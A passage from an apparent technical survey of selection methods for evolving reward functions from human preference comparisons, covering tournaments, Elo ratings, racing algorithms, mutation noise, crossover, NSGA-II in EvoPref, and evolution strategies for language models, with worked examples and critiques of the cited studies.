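Most evolutionary programs add up a candidate's results and then select by the total. The total may be a count of passes or a rating from matches against other candidates. This is simpler than lexicase selection and less sensitive to unreliable answers, but a candidate with a low total tends to be eliminated even if it is the only one that gets some comparison right.

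### Three ways to use a total

In the four-candidate example, A, B, C and D pass 3, 2, 3 and 1 of the five comparisons. Truncation selection keeps the few candidates with the highest totals. Keeping the top two retains A and C but drops B, the only candidate that passes comparison 5. The population then has no candidate that passes comparison 5 unless mutation noise produces one.

Proportional selection draws each candidate with a probability equal to its share of all the passes. The totals add up to 9, so A and C each have a chance of 3/9, B has 2/9 and D has 1/9. The draw favors better candidates only weakly when the totals are close together. With 64 comparisons, a candidate with 37 passes is only 16% more likely to be drawn than one with 32.

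Tournament selection picks a few candidates at random and copies the one with the highest total. With two candidates per tournament, drawn with replacement, there are 16 equally likely draws. A wins the one draw that pairs it with itself, the four that pair it with B or D, and, half the time, the two that pair it with C, so its chance of winning is 6 out of 16.

| Candidate | Total | Keep the top two | Proportional | Two-way tournament | Lexicase |
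|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | kept | 1/3 | 3/8 | 2/5 |
| B | 2 | lost | 2/9 | 3/16 | 4/15 |
| C | 3 | kept | 1/3 | 3/8 | 1/3 |
| D | 1 | lost | 1/9 | 1/16 | 0 |

B's chance of 3/16 shrinks quickly, even in a large population. Suppose there are 250 copies of each candidate and no mutation noise. B wins only when it meets another B or a D, so on average it has 188 copies after one generation, 59 after two and 4 after three. After four it is most likely gone. Lexicase selection would give B about 267 places in every generation, however many copies it has.

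Larger tournaments favour high totals more strongly. In the imaginary population from the previous section, random candidates pass 32 of 64 comparisons on average. One generation of proportional selection raises that average by half a pass. A two-way tournament raises it by about 2.3, a six-way tournament or lexicase selection by about 5, and keeping the top tenth by about 7. At least in this example, lexicase selection keeps B without giving up much progress on the total.

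### The alignment coefficient

A total of 37 passes means little without the number of comparisons. The alignment coefficient puts it on a fixed scale:

alignment = (2 × passes − comparisons) / comparisons

A candidate that passes everything scores 1, one that fails everything scores −1, and one that ranks pairs at random scores about 0. A and C score (6 − 5) / 5 = 0.2, B scores −0.2 and D scores −0.6. Truncation and tournaments give the same results with the coefficient as with the total, since they use only the candidates' order. Proportional selection doesn't work with the coefficient because it can be negative. The four coefficients here add up to −0.4, so A and C would have negative probabilities. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* uses this coefficient to choose which reward functions to train agents on.

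Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the coefficient with a formula that allows for ties:

alignment = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward function ranks as the person did, and Q is the number it ranks in the opposite order. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y is the number that only the person called equal. Without ties, this reduces to the simple formula.

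Ties are common for reward functions that rarely give reward, such as one point for reaching a goal, because most short segments then score zero. Suppose such a function ranks one pair in five correctly and ties on the other four. The formula with ties gives 1/√5, or 0.45, while the simple formula, with each tie counted as a failure, gives −0.6. A function with three passes, one failure and one tie also scores 0.45 on the formula with ties, so that formula can score a reward function that seldom tells two segments apart as highly as one that ranks most pairs correctly.

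Two small user studies suggest that practitioners find the coefficient useful. In the 2025 study, 11 people chose between ready-made reward functions for a simple test task. They chose one that trained a good agent 41% more often when they saw the coefficient. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 63% of trials for the six people who saw the coefficient, and in 20% for the five who didn't. With groups this small, the standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points. One of the researchers supplied all the preferences. Both groups could see how their weights scored every pair, so the people without the coefficient could have counted the passes themselves.

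Muslimani and colleagues then trained reward models on an approximation of the coefficient. They replaced each pass or failure with tanh(α × score difference), which rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and so can be used in gradient-based training. These models matched or beat models trained with the usual Bradley-Terry loss on three control tasks. This weakens one argument for using a population, because if only the total matters and the reward function is a neural network, ordinary training can maximise something very close to the total.

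Totals also hold up well when some answers are wrong. If each answer is wrong with probability η, a candidate that agrees with k of the n correct answers will pass, on average,

ηn + (1 − 2η)k

comparisons. This rises with k whenever η is below one half, so errors narrow the gaps between candidates without changing their average order. With few comparisons, luck can still reverse it. Muslimani and colleagues prove a related result for error rates that vary from pair to pair: the best reward function remains the best if every rate is below one half. The order of imperfect candidates can change in that case, since agreeing on a clear pair then adds more to the expected total than agreeing on a doubtful one.

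### Elo ratings

With stored comparisons, every candidate faces the same tests. In *REvolve*, people judge the candidates against each other, so each one meets only some of the others. Its number of wins then depends on which opponents it met. Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players, correct for this. Every candidate starts with the same rating, often 1500. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B before a match, A's expected score is

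E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

and its rating after the match is

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

where S_A is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. K sets how far one result can move a rating. The expected score is the Bradley-Terry probability again, with β equal to ln(10)/400.

Suppose A has 1600 points, B has 1500, and K is 32. A's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 0.64. If A wins, it gains 32 × 0.36 = 11.5 points and B loses as many. If B wins, it gains 20.5 points and A loses as many, because that result was less likely.

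A difference in rating between two candidates means little unless a chain of matches links them. Suppose A beats B and C beats D, all starting from 1500. A and C now both have 1516, but D may be so weak that even B would beat C every time. Adding 300 points to both C and D would not change the prediction for any match that took place. A search has this problem if it only matches candidates within the same generation. Including a few survivors of earlier generations in the new matches connects the ratings.

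The order of the matches also affects the final ratings. If A and B start with equal ratings and win one match each, whoever won the second match ends about three points ahead. When all the results are available at once, a program can avoid this by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to all of them together, as the Gran Turismo system does for its trained agents. However, this gives an infinite score to a candidate that won every match, unless the program adds a penalty on large scores.

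Ratings based on few matches are imprecise under either method. After 25 matches against equal opponents, the standard error of a candidate's win rate is 10 percentage points, or about 70 Elo points.

### Racing: comparing until the order is clear

In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014) select policies with a racing algorithm, which collects more comparisons only for candidates whose place is still in doubt. A policy can do well on one run and badly on the next, so they count one policy as better than another if its rollouts (complete recorded runs) are preferred to the other's more than half the time. They then rank policies by how many others each one beats, which gives an order even when preferences are circular (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A).

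To choose the best κ of K policies, the race goes as follows.

1. Run every policy that is still in doubt once more, and record the rollout.
2. For each pair of policies, compare the rollouts of one with those of the other and calculate the share that each wins. Two rollouts that nobody can rank count as half a win each.
3. Put a margin of c = √(ln(2K²M/δ) / (2n)) on both sides of each share. Here n is the number of rollouts so far, M is the most that a policy may have, and δ is the accepted probability of a mistake.
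4. Call a pair settled if the whole range lies above one half or below it.
5. Keep a policy for good once it has settled wins over more rivals than K − κ of the others can still beat. Drop it once κ others have more settled wins than it can still reach.
6. Stop comparing a pair once it is settled, or once the program has kept or dropped both of its policies. Return to step 1 until no pairs are left or the rollouts run out.

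Suppose three of seven policies will survive, one has settled wins over five rivals, and four of the others have each lost to at least two. Those four can beat at most four rivals each, so the policy with five wins is certain to be in the top three.

The 2014 pseudocode swaps wins and losses in the lines that decide which policies to keep and which to drop, so a programmer who copied it exactly would keep the losing policies. An earlier paper by Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2013), *Top-k Selection based on Adaptive Sampling of Noisy Preferences*, gives the correct inequalities.

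The race replaces the selection step of an evolution strategy, a search that draws new candidates from a probability distribution and moves the distribution toward the best of them. In the experiments, a standard evolution strategy, CMA-ES, draws seven policies per generation, the race picks three, and CMA-ES uses their order to update the centre and spread of the distribution. CMA-ES uses only the order of the candidates, not their scores, so preferences can replace rewards without any other change.

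### What the race guarantees, and its cost

If no two policies are exactly evenly matched and M is large enough, the race returns the true top κ with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee covers only a single race, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues leave the convergence of the whole search to future work. They suspect that near-certainty in each race is unnecessary because later generations can correct a bad choice. They chose δ = 0.2 after tuning.

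With seven policies and δ = 0.2, the margin is still 23 percentage points after a pair has used all of M = 100 rollouts. The experiments start with M = 3 and raise it by a quarter whenever a race ends undecided. By the formula in step 3, even if one policy wins every comparison, a race can't settle any pair until M reaches about 19, which takes about nine increases. The 2014 pseudocode sorts policies by their number of settled wins, which is zero for every policy in these early races. A program should then fall back on the observed win shares, as the 2013 version does.

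The race is also designed for a judge with no limit on comparisons. Twenty rollouts from each of seven policies give 21 pairs of policies with 400 pairs of rollouts each, or 8,400 comparisons in one generation. A human judge could reduce this to 420 by comparing each rollout with only one from each other policy, which is still more than twice as many as ten people together make per generation in *REvolve*. The formula for the margin would stay the same, since it depends on the number of rollouts.

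No person gave preferences in the 2014 experiments. In a test on artificial random numbers, the preference race needed significantly fewer samples than a race on numerical values and was at least as accurate in most settings. But for normally distributed values, the comparison may favor the preference race, because the numerical race had to assume that values spanned a range of 8, which widened its margins. The 2013 study used ten seasons of results among eight German football teams. Racing found the top three about as reliably as sampling all pairs equally, with roughly a tenth of the comparisons.

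The 2014 study also evolved policies that choose the monthly dose of a cancer drug for simulated patients over six months. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but makes the patient sicker. The preferences came from a fixed rule that ranked any run in which the patient survived above any in which the patient died, and left two runs unranked if the patient died in both. If the patient survived both, one run ranked higher only if it was at least as good on both the worst toxicity and the final tumour size. No other method in the study produced policies that were better than the evolved ones on both average tumour size and toxicity.

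In a second version with less deadly settings, the preference-based methods kept more patients alive than every reward-based method, but earned no more total reward than random or constant doses. The reward function gave −60 for a death and small bonuses for changes in health, and its total evidently didn't track survival. This illustrates why someone might want preferences instead of rewards. But survival was the first criterion in the preference rule, so measuring survival favours methods trained on that rule.

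### Learning a score so that people judge less

*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), published three years before the race, describes a method that needs far fewer judgments. A robot shows an expert one policy at a time, and the expert places it in a ranking of the policies shown before. A program fits a linear score to this ranking, and an evolution strategy then searches for a policy with a high score. The expert sees only the best policy from each search.

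The search in between uses truncation. Each generation makes seven altered copies of the current best policy, and the best of the eight becomes the next parent. The selection score includes a bonus for visiting states that differ from those visited by the archived policies. The bonus grows after a success and shrinks after a failure.

Akrour and colleagues describe a policy by the fraction of time the robot spends in each state, where a state is a group of similar combinations of sensor readings and motor commands. In a maze task, a score fitted to the network's 121 weights gave no speed-up over asking the expert about every policy. With the behavioural description, the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, against 140 without a learned score. On a task where two robots had to explore together, learning was about ten times faster.

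Both tasks ran in simulation with a program as the expert. Each demonstration takes more work than a single comparison because the expert has to rank it among all the earlier ones. Sorting 39 policies takes up to 171 pairwise answers if each answer halves the list of possible positions. On a small grid, a search that ignored the expert and only looked for new behaviour found an optimal policy sooner, at about the 20th demonstration instead of the 30th. The follow-up, *APRIL*, reduces the number of questions further by choosing which ones to ask.

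The race makes no assumption about what good policies have in common, so it has to compare every new policy from scratch. A learned score carries information from one generation to the next, but it can be wrong about behaviour that nobody has judged yet. Busa-Fekete and colleagues themselves suggest training a model to replace some of the judge's answers where comparisons are expensive.

### Alternating between questions and evolution

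*Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to policies that people can read. Its method, PASTEL, evolves decision trees, which choose an action by a series of yes-or-no tests. PASTEL describes each tree by four features: the reward it earns, its depth, its number of leaves, and whether it uses a particular input or action. It represents the user's preferences as a list of weights on these features and keeps three estimates of that list.

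Each round has four parts. The program drops trees that another tree beats on every feature, since a choice between them would reveal nothing about trade-offs. It picks the pair for which the two possible answers would push the estimates in the most different directions. The user says which tree is better, and the program updates each estimate:

new weights = weights + α × (answer − predicted probability) × (features of first tree − features of second tree)

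Finally, a separate evolutionary search for each estimate produces new trees. It chooses parents by tournament, swaps branches between them and makes random changes.

The update is the Elo formula, except that points go to features instead of individual candidates. A new tree therefore has a score before its first match, and trees that share no opponents still have comparable scores. This depends on the features covering everything the user cares about.

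Milani and colleagues tested PASTEL on simulated users with 35 sets of weights, three runs each. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, with 20 questions, and driving around potholes, with 40. They scored the final tree on a scale where 0 was the worst tree and 1 the best that an evolutionary search could find for the user's true weights.

| Version | Pole balancing | Potholes |
|---|---|---|
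| Full method | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| No evolution, only the initial trees | 0.887 | 0.935 |
| All questions first, then evolution | 0.986 | 0.716 |
| Random questions | 0.988 | 0.971 |

On the pothole task, asking all the questions before evolving the trees was much worse than not evolving them. The initial trees covered the good solutions poorly, so the program learned the weights from comparisons between bad trees and then searched hard for trees that scored well under those weights. Christiano and colleagues saw a similar failure when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. Choosing the questions carefully made almost no difference, so a simpler version could leave that step out.

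These scores are probably higher than real users would give, because the simulated users cared about exactly the four features that PASTEL measures and combined them linearly, as it assumes. The test of robustness to random answers is also hard to interpret, because it labels β = 10 as easy and β = 50 as hard, although a larger β makes answers more consistent in the formula given for the users.

### Which scheme to use

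Lexicase selection on stored comparisons is better for keeping a varied set of candidates, provided most of the answers are right. Selection by total score loses candidates like B within a few generations. A total is safer when many answers are wrong and one good candidate is enough, because a wrong answer lowers a good candidate's total by only one but can eliminate it from a lexicase selection event.

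Selection on total score should be stronger when there are more comparisons. Only comparisons on which two candidates differ help show which is better. If two equally good candidates differ on ten comparisons, a given one of them will win by 7 to 3 or more 17% of the time. With a few dozen comparisons, two-way tournaments are therefore a sensible default, because they leave weaker candidates some chance of being selected. With several hundred, larger tournaments or truncation find a single winner faster.

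When people judge the candidates' own behaviour, the choice of method depends mostly on how many answers they can give. With up to about 200 answers, learning weights on features, as Akrour and Milani did, seems best if someone can name features that matter. Otherwise, Elo or Bradley-Terry ratings work for about a dozen candidates if their matches link them all, directly or indirectly. Racing makes sense when a program can supply thousands of judgments per generation.

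None of these schemes is good at keeping a varied set when the answers are unreliable. One could ask each person the same question three times and run lexicase selection on the majority answers. If people err 10% of the time, independently each time, this cuts the error rate to about 3% but requires three times as many answers.

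## Adding noise and keeping the population diverse

Selection only copies existing candidates. In the four-candidate example, repeated selection from A, B, C and D will never produce E, the candidate that passes comparisons 1 to 4.

Mutation noise creates new candidates. The noise is usually Gaussian, which means the program adds to each weight an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. For a linear reward, one can calculate the effect of a given s.

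### How much noise breaks a comparison

A candidate w passes a comparison when its margin m = w·d is above 0, where d is the difference between the features of the two items. If ε is the noise, the copy's margin is

(w + ε)·d = m + ε·d

The term ε·d adds up independent normal numbers, each multiplied by one entry of d. It is therefore normal too, with mean zero and standard deviation s‖d‖, where ‖d‖ is the length of d (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The copy fails when ε·d is below −m, so

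P(the copy fails) = Φ(−m / (s‖d‖))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below x. With m = 0.02 and ‖d‖ = 1, noise of s = 0.01 breaks the comparison 2% of the time. Noise of s = 0.1 breaks it 42% of the time, and a completely random candidate would fail it 50% of the time. The same formula gives the chance that noise repairs a comparison the parent failed by the same margin.

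Noise makes a selected candidate worse on average, because the candidate has more passes to lose than failures to fix. In the lexicase example, the typical winner passed 37 of 64 comparisons, while the average candidate passed 32. If each of the winner's margins is 0.02 in one direction or the other, its noisy copies pass 36.8 comparisons on average at s = 0.01. At s = 0.1 they pass 32.8, so the noise undoes most of the gain from one generation of selection.

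The search needs only some copies to improve, not the average copy. If the comparisons break independently, about 20% of copies at s = 0.01 keep all 37 passes and gain at least one more. At s = 0.1, only about one in 600 million does. At s = 0.005, almost every copy keeps its passes, but only about one in 1,200 gains any. The useful range is wider in practice because real margins vary. With stored features, a program can try several values of s on a few good candidates and count how many copies improve.

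### Noise over many generations

Selection can remove harmful noise only if the noise changes how well a reward function predicts the comparisons. A weight on a feature that hardly varies in the data can therefore drift. Because variances add, noise with a standard deviation of s per generation accumulates to a standard deviation of s√T after T generations. At s = 0.01, that is 0.1 after 100 generations. A pair with a margin of 0.02 that selection never tested would then have a 42% chance of having changed order. This drift can go unnoticed until the reward function is used where the neglected feature matters.

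Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, measured this kind of growth in a language model with 4 billion parameters, trained with an evolution strategy that moved the model at each step by a weighted average of 30 random changes. After 100, 200, 300 and 400 steps, the weights were 87, 123, 150 and 173 units from where they started, almost exactly in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. A random walk with no learning would also have covered about 87 units in the first 100 steps, so nearly all the movement was unrelated to the task, even though the model's accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle rose from about 21% to 75% in those steps.

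Noise also lengthens the weight vector, which reduces the effect of later noise. A linear reward's rankings depend only on the direction of w. If θ is the angle between w and d, then m = ‖w‖‖d‖cos θ, and the formula above becomes Φ(−‖w‖cos θ / s). Doubling the length of w has the same effect as halving the noise. With many weights, random noise is nearly perpendicular to w and lengthens it at almost every step. Suppose w has 4,096 weights and a length of 1. Noise with s = 0.01 has a length of about 0.64 and turns w by about 33 degrees. After 100 generations without selection, w is about 6.5 long, and the same noise turns it by less than 6 degrees.

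Changes are large early and small later only by accident here, though that order may suit a search. Selection may also favour long weight vectors, because their mutated copies still pass more of the comparisons the parent passed. Rescaling w to length 1 after each mutation prevents both effects without changing any ranking, and the programmer can then choose when to reduce s. It also stops candidates with long weight vectors from dominating an average of scores. Rescaling a policy is different, because doubling its last layer changes its probabilities and can change which comparisons it passes.

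Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues report only some of these settings for POPL. They used noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on the robot-arm tasks. In a small synthetic test they ran 100 candidates for 100 generations, but they don't give the noise size for it or for the language-model experiment. For Minigrid they report a "learning rate" of 0.2, which is probably the noise size, since POPL takes no gradient steps. They don't give POPL's population size for Minigrid or the robot tasks, or mention rescaling the weights. In the language-model experiment they subtracted the median reward before combining scores, which removes differences in level but not in scale. Anyone repeating the work would have to look for the missing values in the released code.

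### The one-fifth rule

A program can adjust s as the search runs. The best-known method is the one-fifth success rule of Ingo Rechenberg, a founder of evolution strategies. If more than a fifth of the copies are better than their parents, the program increases s; if fewer are, it reduces s. Very small steps succeed up to half the time on a smooth slope but gain little, while large steps rarely succeed. A simple version multiplies s by 1.2 after each success and divides it by the fourth root of 1.2 (about 1.05) after each failure. One success cancels four failures, so s settles where one copy in five succeeds. In the 64-comparison example, s settles close to 0.01.

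Guo and colleagues use the same two factors in EvoPref, which evolves low-rank adapters, but they change s only once every ten generations. A run of 50 generations allows at most five changes, so s can rise from 0.001 to only about 0.0025, or fall from 0.1 to only about 0.08. Going from 0.1 to 0.01 would take 51 reductions, or 510 generations.

Their own results suggest that the starting value mattered. They ran each setting 15 times and measured coverage, the percentage of 50 prompt clusters on which accuracy exceeded 60%.

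| Initial noise | Median coverage |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 78.2% |
| 0.01 | 82.5% |
| 0.05 | 80.1% |
| 0.1 | 74.3% |

The rule is easier to apply to stored comparisons, because a program can test every copy on the same comparisons as its parent. It can then count a success when the copy dominates the parent, and adjust s in every generation. EvoPref draws new prompts each generation, so a copy may appear to beat its parent because it got easier prompts.

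### Crossover of weights

Crossover makes a new candidate from two parents. For linear rewards, the simplest form is a weighted average, γw₁ + (1 − γ)w₂, with γ between 0 and 1. The child's margin on each comparison is the same weighted average of the parents' margins, so the child passes every comparison that both parents pass.

Averaging two parents can also combine their strengths. Suppose A has a margin of 0.05 on comparison 3 and −0.01 on comparison 4, while C has −0.02 and 0.04. Their equal average has a margin of 0.015 on both. Since A and C both pass comparisons 1 and 2, this child passes the same four comparisons as E. It still fails comparison 5, which both parents fail.

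Averaging two parents always puts the child between them, so repeated crossover makes the candidates more alike. If a hard braking is as bad as losing 1 km under one reward function and 5 km under another, it is as bad as losing 3 km under their child, which may suit neither person. Where groups disagree, it seems safer to cross only candidates with similar records.

Adapters make averaging harder, because a low-rank adapter stores its change to a weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, B and A. Guo and colleagues average the two A matrices and the two B matrices separately, which keeps the adapter small. With γ = ½, however, the child's change is

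¼B₁A₁ + ¼B₂A₂ + ¼B₁A₂ + ¼B₂A₁

Half of the terms multiply one parent's B by the other's A, which gives products that neither parent contained. Flipping the sign of every number in both B and A doesn't change an adapter's behaviour, but averaging the original and flipped versions gives an adapter that does nothing. Averaging the products BA and then reducing the result to the original rank can avoid this, but it takes more computation.

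Crossover nevertheless seemed to help EvoPref, since median coverage fell from 82.5% to 79.0% without it. But one of the two parents always comes from an archive of earlier adapters, and archived adapters can influence the population again only through crossover. The drop may therefore come from cutting off the archive rather than from the lack of averaging.

### Archives, fronts and crowding

An archive keeps candidates that selection might otherwise drop by chance. EvoPref scores each adapter from 0 to 1 on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and divides each scale into ten intervals, for a grid of 1,000 cells. Each cell holds at most one adapter, and a new one replaces it only if it dominates the old one. A typical run tests 1,600 adapters and ends with about 187 in the archive. Each generation uses different prompts, so some of the archived adapters are probably there because their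 prompts were easy. Retesting the whole archive on the same prompts at the end would correct for this.

EvoPref selects parents with NSGA-II, a widely used method from 2002 for problems with several objectives. It first sorts the population into fronts. The first front contains every candidate that no other dominates, the second contains those that are non-dominated once the first front is removed, and so on. Within a front, selection favours candidates in less crowded regions. For each objective, the program sorts the front by that objective and divides the gap between a candidate's two neighbours by the front's full range. The candidate's crowding distance is the sum of these values over all objectives. Candidates at either end of the range get an infinite distance, which protects the extremes.

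Here is an example with two objectives.

| Adapter | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Front | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1 | infinite |
| Q | 0.85 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.74 |
| R | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1 | 1.35 |
| S | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1 | infinite |
| T | 0.80 | 0.75 | 2 | – |

Q's neighbours are P and R. They differ by 0.06 in helpfulness, out of a range of 0.20, and by 0.11 in harmlessness, out of a range of 0.25, so Q's distance is 0.30 + 0.44 = 0.74. In a two-way tournament, the candidate on the lower front wins, and if both are on the same front, the one with the larger distance wins. R therefore beats Q, and any of the first four beats T.

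NSGA-II suits a few graded scores better than hundreds of pass/fail comparisons. With 64 comparisons, almost every candidate is in the first front, so sorting by front barely separates them. Crowding doesn't help either, because most candidates tie on any single comparison, which makes their order and therefore their neighbours arbitrary. To use NSGA-II on human comparisons, one would have to group the comparisons into a few objectives, such as the share of passes on each topic, which lexicase selection doesn't require.

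### What EvoPref found

Guo and colleagues repeated the whole search 30 times. They compared EvoPref with several other evolutionary methods and with DPO and ORPO, which use gradient descent to train one model directly on stored comparisons. All the methods had the same computing budget.

| Method | Median coverage |
|---|---|
| DPO | 67.1% |
| Random search | 68.8% |
| ORPO | 70.0% |
| CMA-ES on a weighted sum of the scores | 72.5% |
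| MOEA/D, another multi-objective method | 76.9% |
| SMS-EMOA, another multi-objective method | 78.2% |
| EvoPref | 82.5% |
| EvoPref without the archive | 71.2% |
| EvoPref without crowding | 70.0% |
| EvoPref with 8 adapters | 75.1% |
| EvoPref with 64 adapters | 84.2% |

EvoPref also gave formulaic answers less often. More than 90% of its output followed the same template on 11.0% of prompts, compared with 20.6% of prompts for ORPO. The two were almost equal on a general test of preference accuracy, at 75.5% and 75.0%.

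Thirty runs per method is unusually thorough for this field. Because the evolutionary methods optimised the same scores, the differences among them suggest that keeping a spread of trade-offs helps when the objectives conflict.

EvoPref's advantage over DPO and ORPO is much harder to interpret, because the methods differed in what they optimised as well as in how they searched. DPO and ORPO learned from 170,000 human comparisons, while EvoPref selected on its three automatic scores. Random search also reached higher coverage than DPO, but Guo and colleagues don't report a score for the untuned model, so one can't tell whether random search improved the model or DPO made it worse.

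Some of the tests also overlap with the selection scores. The honesty score used in selection came from 100 of the 817 questions in the final honesty test. EvoPref scored 53.3% on the full test and ORPO 51.5%, a difference of about 15 questions, so improvement on the 100 reused questions could account for all of it. The search and the final safety test also used the same safety classifier.

It is also unclear whether EvoPref's coverage describes one adapter or the whole archive. The ablations suggest the whole archive. The archive affects the search only by supplying crossover partners, yet removing it caused a drop of 11.3 points, while removing crossover altogether caused a drop of only 3.5. The rest of the drop probably comes from having fewer adapters to choose from at the end. If so, the main comparison may be between about 187 adapters and a single ORPO model, and it would be fairer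 to compare EvoPref with an equally large set of gradient-trained models.

Guo and colleagues support their result with a formula that is supposed to predict 80% coverage, but with the values they give, it yields 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. EvoPref is reasonable evidence for using crowding and an archive in a search with a few graded objectives, but weak evidence that evolution learns human preferences better than gradient descent.

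### The case for using gradients

Random noise ignores information that a gradient would provide. A gradient gives the slope for every weight and takes only as much computation as a few tests, while one test of a random change gives only a score. With n weights, the part of a random step that points in the best direction is typically about 1/√n of its length, which is 1/64 for 4,096 weights but about 1/84,000 for 7 billion.

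Random search becomes more practical when only a few weights evolve, as in POPL, which evolves just the last layer. But this also makes gradients easier to use. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to frozen features is a logistic regression, which has no local optima worse than the global one and which gradient methods solve quickly. Since evolution has no speed advantage here, the reason to use it must be that a population keeps several reward functions, while a single fit gives only one. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues acknowledge the lack of gradients as a limitation and suggest adding them. One could keep lexicase selection but replace part of the noise with a few gradient steps, using a different small random set of comparisons for each copy.

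Another reply is to combine the two methods, using evolution only for the parts that have no gradient. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, trained a language model's weights by reinforcement learning while evolving its system prompts, the written instructions it receives before each problem. Because Gaussian noise can't be added to text, a language model edited the best prompts instead. On one set of difficult competition problems, the combination solved 45.1%, compared with 38.8% for reinforcement learning alone, and it also beat prompt evolution alone. The rewards came from checking answers, not from people. The same division could work for preferences, with a gradient fitting the weights of each reward function and evolution changing which features the function uses.

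### Evolution strategies for language models

Recent results seem to challenge the whole objection. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters using only 30 noisy copies per step. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies on models with at most a few million parameters. The method keeps one central model, tests the copies, and moves the centre by

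change = (α/N) × the sum of Zᵢεᵢ

where N is the number of copies, εᵢ is the noise in copy i, α is the step size, and Zᵢ is how many standard deviations copy i's score lies above or below the average. On an arithmetic puzzle, accuracy rose by 36 percentage points averaged over seven models, compared with 18 to 21 points for two gradient-based reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO.

Later studies found a smaller advantage for evolution. On the same kind of puzzle, Hoy and colleagues measured 75% to 79% for the evolution strategy and 75% for GRPO. *ESSA*, which evolves only a few thousand numbers after ordinary supervised training, scored 87% on school mathematics, the same as GRPO training all the weights. On following instructions, it scored 56%, compared with 69% for GRPO. But when GRPO trained the same kind of small parameter set, it reached at most 51% on a harder mathematics test,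 while evolution reached 72%.

These results don't carry over directly to learning from stored comparisons. Evolution's best results come from reinforcement learning, where gradient methods are weakest. The program can't differentiate the reward with respect to the weights, so GRPO has to estimate a gradient from sampled answers, and the estimate is noisy. With stored comparisons and a Bradley-Terry loss, the gradient is exact and takes little computation.

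*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why so few copies are enough. In its experiments, the central model kept improving even when all 30 copies were worse than it. Random changes of the same size damage all the copies by a similar amount, but copies that moved in a helpful direction are damaged slightly less. Averaging keeps the helpful part at full strength and reduces the random part by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. Even then, a 7-billion-parameter model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for each unit of useful movement, and it evidently tolerates this.

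To test whether the averaging mattered, Dailey and colleagues instead moved the centre toward the best of the 30 copies, by the length of a normal update. The model still learned, but less well. They also tried noise small enough for some copies to beat the centre, and progress was much slower, because small irregular jumps in the score hid the differences between copies. If σ₀ is the size of these jumps and Q describes the curvature of the score, their model puts the best noise size at

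s = (2σ₀² / tr(Q²))^(1/4)

where tr(Q²) is the sum of the squared curvatures in all directions. Rougher scores call for more noise, and stronger curvature calls for less. The one-fifth rule would fail here: with no successful copies, it would keep reducing s to the range where the model learned slowly.

A loop like POPL's can't benefit from this effect, because it keeps individual copies with all their noise. If every copy is worse than its parent, the next generation is worse too. Keeping a few unchanged parents in each generation would prevent this with almost no extra computation. Averaging addresses the complaint about efficiency, but it leaves only one model, and maintaining a population was the reason for using evolution.

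The surviving model may still give varied answers. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with either an evolution strategy or GRPO, then tested it on six tasks. With one attempt per problem, GRPO solved 47.1% on average and the evolution strategy 45.9%. With 32 attempts, the evolution strategy solved 80.4% at least once and GRPO 77.0%, which was less than the untrained model's 78.6%. Running the two methods in sequence gave mixed results. On competition mathematics, evolution followed by GRPO had the best average with 32 attempts, but on the 3-billion-parameter model the same order did worse than either method alone. These results concern varied solutions to problems with one correct answer, which are not the same as separate reward functions for people who disagree.

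Random drift may also damage abilities that the training doesn't test. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found that an evolution strategy matched GRPO on new tasks but lost more of the model's earlier abilities. Hoy and colleagues found that, after training on four tasks in a row, general knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution and rose to 78.3% with GRPO, but the evolved model followed instructions better. Ba and colleagues found little forgetting, even though evolution moved the weights more than 40 times as far as GRPO did, and they attribute the earlier result to overfitting on a small training set. Until this is settled, it makes sense to test a model regularly on unrelated tasks when evolving all of it. Evolving only the last layer avoids most of the risk, since the network below it doesn't change.

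Larger populations are also becoming practical. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) build the noise for each weight matrix from two thin random matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the thinnest version needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. This made training with large populations about a hundred times faster and allowed more than a million copies per step. They also show that as a model grows, the noise on each weight must shrink faster than 1/√n for the update to approach the true gradient. The copies are still used to update a single central model, so keeping several groups' preferences this way would require several central models, each with its own selection of comparisons.

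## Evolving reward code written by language models

When the candidate reward functions are short programs, a language model modifies them instead of Gaussian noise, because a random change to code usually stops it from running. The model also writes the first generation, so the search starts from sensible guesses. Testing a program usually means training an agent on it, so a whole search can test only about a hundred candidates.

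### From a task description to a generation of programs

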